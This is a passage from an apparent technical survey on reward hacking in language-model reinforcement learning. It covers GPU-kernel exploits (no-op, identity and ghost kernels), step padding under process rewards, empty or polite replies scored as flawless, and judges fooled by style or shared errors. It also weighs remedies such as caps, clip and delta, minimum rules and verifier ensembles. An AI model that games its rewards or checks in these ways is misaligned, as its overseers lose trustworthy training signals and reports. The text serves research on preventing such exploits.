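| Baseline kernel | Calls the standard PyTorch operation | No |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | No |
| Identity kernel | Runs PyTorch, then copies the result with a kernel | Yes |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones | Yes |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and discards its result | Yes |
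| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Yes |

For the other four, Tehrani and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge. The prompt described the known exploits and included an extra label for unfamiliar ones.

The sigmoid was not enough because the exploit still earned more than honest attempts. An exploit that runs as fast as the baseline earns 0.55. Honest attempts would have earned about 0.21 on average if they succeeded 43.7% of the time, as GPT-5 did before training, and every correct kernel ran at GPT-5's average speed. Capping the reward at 0.25 would give the exploit 0.25 and honest attempts an average of 0.11, so the exploit would still earn more than twice as much.

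Both teams also adjusted the shape of the reward, but to balance correctness against speed. Baronio and colleagues, for example, tried a correctness bonus of 1 instead of 0.3 and found that the model concentrated on correctness and did less to explore faster kernels. Such changes affect which honest kernels the model tends to write, but they cannot separate an honest kernel from an exploit that passes the same tests at the same speed.

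*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases into two kinds. When the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing, designers generally have to change what they reward. When a loophole lets the model bypass the task, they usually have to fix the environment or enforce a rule they had left unstated. "Write your own kernel" was such a rule. Among the fixes of this second kind in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, protecting the evaluation code was the single measure that reduced exploits most, by 41.5%, followed by restricting file access, which reduced them by 36.9%.

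### When a cap still helps

The best argument for caps is that they remove the extra reward for exploits that outscore honest responses. If seven honest responses and one exploit all reach the cap, every advantage is zero. Without the cap, an exploit with an extreme score would get an advantage of +2.65, and training would strongly push even a model that does well honestly toward the exploit.

This argument holds only if the score can exceed what honest work earns and honest work reaches the cap nearly every time. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't meet the first condition, because no response can earn more than an honest pass. The second condition fails on hard problems. If one of the seven honest responses scores zero, the exploit gets +0.38 and the honest responses average −0.05.

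Limiting extreme scores can also slow an exploit without stopping it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three algorithms and found GRPO the most consistently resistant to exploitation. The paper attributes this to standardization, which dilutes extreme rewards and so slows both learning and exploitation. GRPO's hacking rate was still between 48% and 53% across model sizes.

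With partial credit, honest programs that fail some tests can still reach the cap. Suppose a program earns 0.1 for each of ten tests it passes. Seven honest programs score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, and an exploit scores 1. The exploit's advantage is +1.98 and the honest average is −0.28. With a cap of 0.6, six of the honest programs tie with the exploit. Its advantage falls to +0.38 and the honest average rises to −0.05, so the gap between them shrinks by about 80%.

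With this cap, a program passing all ten tests earns no more than one passing six. That makes sense if six tests are good enough, but not if the designer wants finished programs. Partial credit also gives the model new ways to earn reward without solving the task. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels for compiling or running, their model began to produce kernels that compiled but gave wrong results.

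A cap can also help when the reward has a second part that the cap leaves alone. *MO-GRPO* shows that rescaling the parts of a summed reward by different amounts can reverse which of two responses GRPO prefers. Suppose an extra check catches the exploit with probability *q* and replaces its reward with −1. The exploit then averages (1 − *q*)*c* − *q*, while honest attempts that succeed 30% of the time average 0.3*c*. The exploit earns less if

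*q* > 0.7*c* / (1 + *c*)

With full reward for a pass, the check must catch more than 35% of exploits. With a cap of 0.5, it needs to catch slightly more than 23%, and with a cap of 0.1, about 6.4%. A low cap can make a weak check sufficient if the check rarely flags honest work, because lowering the cap also makes the penalty for a false alarm larger relative to the reward for a pass. If the check never catches the exploit, *q* is zero and no positive cap makes honest work earn more than the exploit.

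## Limiting rewards that add up over steps

Some training setups score every step of a solution and add up the scores. Even though no single score exceeds 1, the model can then raise the total without limit by writing extra steps that are correct but useless, which requires no verifier errors. Limiting the total removes this incentive, but it does not help when the verifier scores the steps themselves too highly. Some limits also create a new incentive to write almost nothing.

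Researchers call the step scores process rewards. They usually come from a process reward model, a neural network that reads a solution up to the end of a step and estimates whether that step is sound. Process rewards are meant to show where a long solution went wrong and to provide a training signal even when every attempt fails. An answer checker does neither, because it judges only the final answer.

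### Padding a solution with easy steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added process rewards to the usual reward for a correct answer. Apart from a KL penalty, a solution with *K* steps earned

*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r<sub>K</sub>* + 5 × Correct

Here *r<sub>k</sub>* is the reward for step *k*, and Correct is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the plain version, *r<sub>k</sub>* is *R<sub>k</sub>*, the process reward model's score for the step.

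Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, trained this way on mathematics problems, began to write more and more steps. For a question about a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97). Later steps contained only an emoji or a single word and scored between 0.12 and 0.20, but they still raised the total because no score was negative. The response earned a total reward of 146.42, which requires more than 140 steps.

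The high scores for the early steps were consistent with the labels used to train the process reward model. Gao and colleagues had labeled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer, and a needless step rarely prevents that.

### Clip and delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

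*r<sub>k</sub>* = min(*R<sub>k</sub>* − η, 0)

An extra step can then add nothing, and it costs something if it scores below η. The second remedy, delta, rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one's:

- *r<sub>k</sub>* = *R<sub>k</sub>* − *R*<sub>*k*+1</sub> for steps before the second-to-last
- *r*<sub>*K*−1</sub> = *R*<sub>*K*−1</sub> for the second-to-last step
- *r<sub>K</sub>* = 0 for the last step, which the reward for a correct answer covers

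When the trainer adds these up, every score except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(*R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>2</sub>) + (*R*<sub>2</sub> − *R*<sub>3</sub>) + … + (*R*<sub>*K*−2</sub> − *R*<sub>*K*−1</sub>) + *R*<sub>*K*−1</sub> = *R*<sub>1</sub>

The total can't exceed 1, however many steps the solution has.

Suppose a four-step solution has scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The model pads it with six easy steps, each scored 0.95, just before the final step. The table uses a clip threshold of 0.80.

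| Step of the padded solution | Plain score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 4 to 8 (padding), each | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 (padding) | 0.95 | 0 | +0.95 |
| 10 (final step) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total with padding** | **9.00** | **−0.10** | **0.90** |
| **Total without padding** | **3.30** | **−0.10** | **0.90** |

Under the plain sum, the padded solution earns 9.00 even with a wrong answer, more than the 8.30 the unpadded solution earns with a correct one. Under clip and delta, padding doesn't change the reward, and a correct answer is always worth 5 more than a wrong one with the same step scores.

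Averaging the scores is a weaker remedy because padding can still raise the average, from 0.825 to 0.90 in the example. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) based 40% of the reward on the share of steps judged correct, and their model padded its solutions by splitting simple operations into many tiny steps. Gao and colleagues also tested averaging and a per-step penalty on artificially padded solutions, and both could still favor a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times.

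Delta stops the model from gaining reward through the number of steps, but it leaves a mild preference for easy steps that the totals don't show. Training credits each step with its return, the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Under delta, the return of any step but the last is its own score plus the reward for a correct answer, because the subtraction that cancels that score is applied to the previous step. If the model can continue with a hard step scored 0.70 or an easy one scored 0.95, the easy step gets 0.25 more credit. If the reward for a correct answer is 5, this difference outweighs a loss of up to 5 percentage points in the chance of solving the problem. Clip does not create this preference, because an easy step adds nothing to the return and the model still incurs the hard step's penalty later.

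The table shows Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, when it always chose the most likely next token.

| Reward during training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Correct answer + plain sum | 11.16 |
| Correct answer + clip | 30.30 |
| Correct answer + delta | 30.68 |
| Correct answer + clip and delta | 31.44 |

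The figure for the plain sum comes from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell later. Clip and delta fixed the problem, but the process rewards then contributed little. Across six models, adding process rewards with both remedies changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. When the models sampled their responses at random, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

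### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

A plain sum also lets a solution make up for a wrong step with several good ones, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the sum for most of the trouble with process rewards, which DeepSeek had listed among its unsuccessful attempts. When developers use step scores to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest score. Cheng and colleagues applied the same rule to training, which then maximizes the average of

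min(*R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>, …, *R<sub>n</sub>*)

The four-step solution above is worth 0.70 with or without padding. Every step up to and including the weakest one gets the lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0.

In practice, the method approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results:

*r<sub>k</sub>* = *R<sub>k</sub>* × exp(−*R<sub>k</sub>*/*T*) / Σ exp(−*R<sub>j</sub>*/*T*), summed over all steps *j*

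A smaller *T* puts more weight on the weakest step. Cheng and colleagues used *T* = 0.1, which gives the four-step solution a reward of about 0.76 and the padded one 0.80, so padding still earns slightly more. This advantage becomes negligible when one step scores far below the rest, as a step with a clear error should.

The researchers trained a process reward model on human labels and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. With the plain sum, training of the 7B mathematics model collapsed at step 25. In one wrong response that shows why, the first three steps only planned the solution and the next six attempted it. The sum gave the planning steps positive advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and the other six negative ones, so the model was learning to plan without solving. The minimum rule gave all nine steps negative advantages.

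Training with the minimum rule stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The next table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The last column shows results when the trainer also checked final answers on a tenth of the problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer checker only | Minimum rule only | Minimum rule + some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
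| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The runs with process rewards also needed only about 30% as many steps to match the answer checker's accuracy on one of the tests. Their score of 53.3 is 5 points higher than the answer checker's, but 4.5 of those points come from a single small test, AMC23.

### From too many steps to too few

The table reports the best saved version of each model, so it doesn't show how the runs that used only the minimum rule ended. At about training step 270 in the 7B mathematics run, the step scores kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A polite phrase contains no error, and the process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that step, so the score doesn't reflect that no solution will follow. Cheng and colleagues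 saw this failure in every run that used only process rewards.

The minimum rule encourages replies with few steps because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Clip has the same weakness, since its highest possible total is zero and a response with no doubtful steps earns that total. Only the reward for a correct answer gives the model a reason to attempt the hard steps.

Other formulas accidentally reward short solutions. In one version of their method, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward from every step, which penalized solutions with more steps. The model stopped writing the blank lines that separated steps, so the whole solution counted as one step. Rahman and colleagues saw the same behavior when they divided each step's reward by the number of steps.

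Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, observed a faster collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. The only reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Within 100 steps of training, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A small model can rarely solve AIME problems, so real attempts would have risked low scores for little gain.

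The same process reward model, Qwen's, had resisted a different attack. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the best string raised the average score given by Skywork-1.5B, another process reward model, from 0.31 to 0.92, but lowered the average given by Qwen's from 0.29 to 0.25. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the minimum rule protected Qwen's model, because raising one step's score lowered others. In reinforcement learning, the policy got around this protection by leaving out the other steps.

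### Steps the scorer wrongly likes

None of these rules lowers the reward for a step that the process reward model overrates. Suppose the model being trained replaces the second step of the four-step solution, scored 0.70, with a confident bluff scored 0.95. The clipped total rises from −0.10 to 0, and the minimum rises from 0.70 to 0.80. Delta's total stays at 0.90, but the return for the second step rises by 0.25 if the answer's correctness doesn't change.

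Tiwari and colleagues also trained a policy with Skywork-1.5B, using only the score of the last step, so rewards could not add up over steps. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what had raised the score, they had another model rephrase the responses without changing the mathematics. The average score on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so about 43% of the gain had come from style.

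Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, multiplied the step scores instead of adding them. No score exceeds 1, so extra steps cannot raise the product. In the example, padding lowers it from 0.45 to 0.33. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored only 31.16% on GSM8K after training on this reward, compared with 71.11% after training with an answer checker. The 7B model scored almost the same with both, at 92.00% and 92.33%. The difference between the two models may not be due to size alone, because the 7B runs updated only a small set of added weights.

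Wrong responses with high products of step scores were longer and had more steps than wrong responses with low ones. A product cannot reward length itself, so the process reward model presumably gave higher scores to steps in wordy, neatly structured responses. A second process reward model did not show the same preference. It gave responses from the model trained on the product an average score of 0.03, compared with 0.51 from the process reward model used in training.

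### Process rewards as a supplement

Checking a tenth of the answers prevented the empty replies in Cheng and colleagues' main experiment, but training still collapsed when they doubled the weight of the process rewards. The collapse came at step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted. Treating such responses as wrong did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

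Agrawal and colleagues use process rewards only when every response in a group fails the answer check. With this rule, the 1.5B model trained on the product scored 71.00% on GSM8K, almost the same as with the answer checker alone. Process rewards can help on prompts where every response fails. When trained only on problems it had always failed, the model scored 64.52% on GSM8K with the product and 49.43% with the answer checker.

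The full method replaces the product with the sum of the scores from each step onward, standardized within the group, and reached 72.10%. Standardization cancels any increase that all these sums share, but a padded response in a group of unpadded ones still has larger sums, so padding can again be rewarded on prompts where every response fails. The rule also does not prevent exploits of the answer checker, because once one passes, the checker alone determines the update.

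Rahman and colleagues had more success with a verifier that writes out a check of every step and then gives one verdict on the whole solution. Using only that verdict as the reward, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when they trained it with reference answers. With a single verdict, the model can't accumulate reward over steps, but it could still earn full reward without solving the problem. In early runs, it appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the verifier judged that one instead. Rewards were perfect while accuracy on new problems fell to nearly zero. The researchers prevented this by giving no reward to responses that contained more than one final answer or continued after the final answer.

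## Taking the lowest score from several verifiers

Even with a capped score or a limited total, the reward still depends on one verifier, so a response that fools that verifier earns full reward. A designer can instead score each response with several verifiers and use the lowest score. An exploit then earns nothing unless it fools all of them. But verifiers often make the same mistakes, and training moves the model toward responses that exploit those shared mistakes.

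### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose *k* verifiers give a response the scores *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R<sub>k</sub>*. Three common rules turn them into one reward:

- The mean is (*R*<sub>1</sub> + … + *R<sub>k</sub>*) / *k*.
- The minimum is min(*R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R<sub>k</sub>*).
- The variance-penalized mean is the mean minus λ times the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

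With pass-or-fail verdicts, the minimum is 1 only if every verifier accepts. If a share *f* of the verifiers accept, the mean is *f* and the variance is *f*(1 − *f*), so the third rule gives *f* − λ*f*(1 − *f*). The table applies the rules to three verifiers.

| Rule | None accept | One accepts | Two accept | All accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1 |
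| Variance penalty, λ = 3 | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the reward is the mean of the verifiers' scores, a model can still raise it by exploiting a single faulty verifier. With three verifiers that give scores of 0 or 1, an exploit that always works on one of them gets a reward of 0.33, which is more than honest attempts average on a problem the model solves less than a third of the time. The problem is worse when scores have no upper limit. If one verifier gives a response 30 and the other two give it 0, the mean is 10 and the minimum is 0.

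The variance penalty reduces the reward for fooling one verifier. With three verifiers and λ above 1.5, however, a response that one verifier accepts earns less than a response that all three reject, which could discourage correct solutions in an unusual format. When all the verifiers accept, every rule gives full reward.

### Origins in learned reward models

Researchers first tested these rules on language models with learned reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of a reward model that differed only in their random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgment, and in some experiments they mislabeled a quarter of the training examples to imitate disagreement among people.

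In the first experiments, the highest-scoring response was chosen from as many as 12,500 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, true quality never declined when the score was the minimum or included a variance penalty, but it declined when the score was the mean and the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced the decline, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

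An ensemble helps only if its members make different errors. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that members built from small sets of added weights were too alike. They trained the members to differ and subtracted the standard deviation of the scores from the reward. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, added a penalty for each member's own uncertainty, which the next section covers.

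Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds. They used ensembles of reward models to pick the best of several summaries and compared the picks with ordinary summaries from the same model. The picks won 90% of the time when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, 87.3% when only their fine-tuning differed, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The ensemble figures come from averaging the members' scores, which was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine them. Taking the lowest score did worse overall, though the differences between methods were small.

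Reward models trained on comparisons have no common zero point, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to align the models' scores before taking the minimum. Pass-or-fail verifiers don't have this problem.

Even the ensembles with separate pretraining did not end reward hacking. After training, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave these responses higher scores, so taking the minimum would not have helped. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this pattern by proving that an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that best fits the biased average.

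### Three verifiers with independent or shared errors

Suppose three verifiers each accept 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, and a response passes only if all three accept it. If the verifiers' errors are independent, their acceptance rates multiply, as *Odds Law* (2026) proves for any number of verifiers. The false positive rate falls to 0.1³ = 0.1%, but only 0.9³ = 72.9% of correct responses pass. Youden's index *J*, which determines the direction of training under random errors, falls from 0.80 to about 0.73.

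The next table adds a case in which all three verifiers accept the same 2% of wrong responses. Each verifier still accepts 10% of wrong responses overall, and the remaining errors are independent.

| Rule | Correct responses accepted | Wrong accepted, independent errors | *J* | Wrong accepted, 2% fool all three | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.80 |
| At least two of three accept | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.94 | 3.9% | 0.93 |
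| All three accept | 72.9% | 0.1% | 0.73 | 2.1% | 0.71 |

A majority vote is clearly better than unanimity against random errors. Unanimity's lower *J* does not always slow learning, though, because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 75% of responses are wrong, the average advantage gap between correct and wrong responses rises from 1.75 with one verifier to 1.88 when all three must accept. If 25% are wrong, it falls from 1.75 to 1.46.

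Unanimity also does better when verifiers mainly err by accepting flawed answers. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested models as judges of advanced mathematical proofs. Two models recognized more than 95% of correct proofs but only 32.0% and 30.7% of flawed ones, on a strict measure that also required the right reasons. If three independent judges each accepted 95% of correct proofs and 68% of flawed ones, all three would accept 86% of correct proofs and 31% of flawed ones, which would double *J* from 0.27 to 0.54.

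Adding verifiers with the same blind spot cannot bring false positives below the shared 2%. If the responses in that 2% have some feature that the model can learn to produce, their share will grow, because each of them always earns 1. A correct response earns only 0.729 on average, so even a model that always solves the problem would gain by producing these responses instead. With a single verifier, a correct response would earn 0.90, so requiring unanimity increases the reward advantage of any exploit that fools all the verifiers.

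This calculation assumes that the verifiers reject correct responses at random. If they instead reject particular formats or phrases, the model can learn to avoid these, as Egashira and colleagues' models did. Honest solutions can then recover most of the lost reward.

### Training runs on verifiable tasks

Few training runs test these rules directly on verifiable tasks. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, list combining judges as untested in reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from runs in which an output must pass several different checks.

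A test suite already takes the lowest score, because a program passes only if it passes every test. In Zhang's experiment on short Python problems, adding more tests of the same kind made little difference. Liu, Xu and colleagues, however, removed most of the cheating by checking that a GPU kernel had actually run, which comparing outputs had missed.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, combined a correctness check with a second reward for a different property, such as brevity. When they added the two rewards, models learned to earn the second reward with wrong answers. Asked for the remainder when 46<sup>925</sup> is divided by 21, one model replied only "Answer: 1", but the correct answer is 4. In programming, models earned a reward for speed by writing programs that exited immediately.

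The researchers prove that this outcome should be expected in a simplified model of GRPO. If earning either reward alone gets equal credit, training favors the one that is easier to earn reliably, whatever the model's starting point. Taking the minimum avoids this result because it gives no credit for brevity alone, but it also gives none for a long correct answer. Li and colleagues instead reward correctness and add the brevity bonus only when the answer is correct.

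With this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the rewards were added. Its responses were also 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Lowering the brevity reward's weight only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. The experiment supports giving one reward only when the other check passes, but it does not test several verifiers of correctness.

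Some systems use a softer version of the same idea. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training tool-using agents, caps the judge's score at 0.2 if the response shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved. A fabricated answer can still get some credit, but much less than full marks.

Mathematical proofs have no short answer to compare, so developers often have a model judge them several times. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reject a proof if any check finds a flaw. Their best method checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for up to seven checks. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate fell from 91.7% to 85.0% for correct proofs and from about 34% to 18.4% for flawed ones.

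Seven independent checks with the original error rates would have accepted 55% of correct proofs and only 0.05% of flawed ones. The comparison is rough, because the later checks cover only parts of a proof, but the gap suggests that the checks often miss the same flaws. Majority voting barely improved the verdicts, because when a flaw is hard to spot, the other checks outvote the one that finds it.

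How often this caution leads to rejecting correct proofs depends on the judge. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but GPT-5-mini had rejected, and found critical errors in 10 of them. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. As *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) notes, adding checks can only add rejections, so a judge that reports nonexistent flaws becomes less useful as checks are added.

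Both papers tested their methods as verifiers but not as rewards. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) did use a proof-judging model in training. It scaled up checking to label difficult proofs automatically and used a further check, called meta-verification, to test whether reported flaws were real. The trained model reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Because the system combined several techniques, this result does not show how much repeated checking contributed.

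In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V (2026) trained models in an environment where the true reward can be computed exactly, using verifiers with seven kinds of defect. With one verifier that erred toward acceptance, the models padded their responses, and the training score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The true score also fell in all ten repetitions under other settings, clearly in seven. This is some evidence for stricter verifiers in general, but the study did not compare ways of combining them.

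Answer checking often takes the highest score from several verifiers instead of the lowest. In a rule-then-model cascade, which a later section covers, a model rechecks only the answers that a rule rejected, so an answer passes if either the rule or the model accepts it.

### How often judges err together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of language models provides. Nine frontier models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

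A standard formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent votes:

*k*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *c* is their average correlation. For the panel of nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.96, and at this correlation even an unlimited number would provide fewer than 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

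The number of effective votes measures how noisy the panel's average error is. When taking the minimum score, how often all the judges are wrong at once matters more. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The items were classification questions, so these rates may differ for solutions that a model has learned to tailor to the judges.

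Newer and more accurate models do not seem to make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three provided about 1.4 effective votes.

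The errors of frontier judges and small open models overlapped much less. Adding five open models to six frontier judges raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the open models averaged 66% accuracy. If their errors were independent, all five would choose the better response about one time in eight, so a unanimity rule would reject most good responses. A designer who takes the lowest score therefore needs verifiers that make different errors and rarely reject correct work.

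Disagreement among judges cannot reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each judge's score as the true quality plus a shared error and an error of its own. If the errors are unrelated, the variance of the average score's error is

Var(shared error) + Var(own error) / *k*

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first, the shared error. A variance penalty doesn't help with the shared error either, because it depends only on differences between judges. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error cannot be identified from the scores alone. If a response's true quality were one point lower and the shared error one point higher, every judge's score would be unchanged.

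Searching through more responses makes the verifiers' shared error more harmful, because the top response is more likely to have scored highest because of error. Afrin and Shihab bound how much the highest score can overstate true quality on average. The part of the bound that depends on the search grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses, so it roughly doubles when that number rises from 8 to 8,000.

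### A training judge against a panel of three

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, tracked what happens when a model trains against one judge and a stricter panel scores the same responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. The judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

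Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. The first two columns of figures show the share of all criteria that each judge wrongly accepted before training.

| Training judge | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science | New credits wrong, medicine | New credits wrong, science |
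|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 19.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 5.5% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge's errors also hurt results on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. The medical experiment showed a similar rise in wrong credits with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

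All three panel members rejected every credit counted as wrong, so adding any one of them to the reward and taking the minimum would have blocked those credits. But the researchers used the panel only for evaluation, so nobody knows which exploits the model would have found if it had trained against the panel.

The two training judges also made the same types of mistakes in almost the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Across all runs, 36.0% of wrong credits came from accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, 34.6% from treating something unstated as if the answer had said it, and 29.4% from matching the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim. Taking the lower score from two such judges would still give wrong credit when both make the same mistake.

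A panel cannot correct a faulty rubric, because judges that apply the same rubric all miss whatever it leaves out. On the medical questions, after training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points, but its answers were longer, less relevant and less accurate.

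### When the lowest score removes the incentive

Let *a* be the probability that an exploit passes every verifier, *p* the probability that an honest attempt solves the problem, and *t* the probability that a correct solution passes every verifier. If wrong honest attempts almost never pass, the exploit earns less than honest work when

*a* < *pt*

If at least one verifier always rejects the exploit, *a* is zero, and even a small chance of solving the problem honestly has a higher expected reward. On a problem the model cannot solve, both strategies receive zero reward, so training favors neither. To remove the incentive altogether, at least one verifier must always reject each exploit the model can reach, but it can be a different verifier for each exploit.

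A verifier that catches the exploit only sometimes may not be enough. Suppose one verifier rejects the exploit half the time and the other verifiers always accept it, so *a* = 0.5. If the model solves 60% of problems and 72.9% of correct solutions pass, honest attempts earn 0.44 on average, which is still less than the 0.5 the exploit earns.

Taking the lowest score rules out some exploits, but not those that pass every verifier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used a single judge to test what happens when some exploits are ruled out. The researchers predicted in advance which loophole a model would exploit first, based on how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. The prediction was correct in all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold. When the researchers blocked the most likely loophole, exploitation started later and moved to another pattern.

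The delay can be long if the remaining exploit is rare. Suppose 5% of a model's responses use an exploit that fools one verifier and 0.1% use one that fools all three. With the reward gap and the standard deviation held fixed, the earlier growth equation implies that the rarer exploit takes about 40 times as long to reach half of all responses. Meanwhile, the model may learn to solve the problems honestly. If the verifiers reliably accept correct work, this closes the reward gap, except on problems the model cannot learn to solve.

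Verifiers that work in different ways are most likely to catch each other's errors. A judging model may accept "Thought process:" as an answer, but a program that compares final answers will reject it, so the exploit earns no reward when the lower score is used. However, honest solutions must also pass the program. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. On those science questions, this pairing would withhold the reward from roughly half of correct answers.

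## Penalizing, dropping or keeping doubtful outcomes

When two verifiers disagree, one of them is wrong. A single verifier's verdict can also be doubtful. In either case, the trainer must accept a verdict, leave the response out of the update (masking), or lower its score. Masking avoids reinforcing a doubtful response but does not discourage the model from writing similar ones. A penalty can remove the incentive to exploit the verifier if it is large enough to make up for the exploits it misses and rarely falls on legitimate responses.

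### What makes a verdict doubtful

Doubt usually has one of five causes:

- A truncated response hits the length limit before it gives an answer, so the verifier has nothing to check.
- A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next, for example because it depends on timing.
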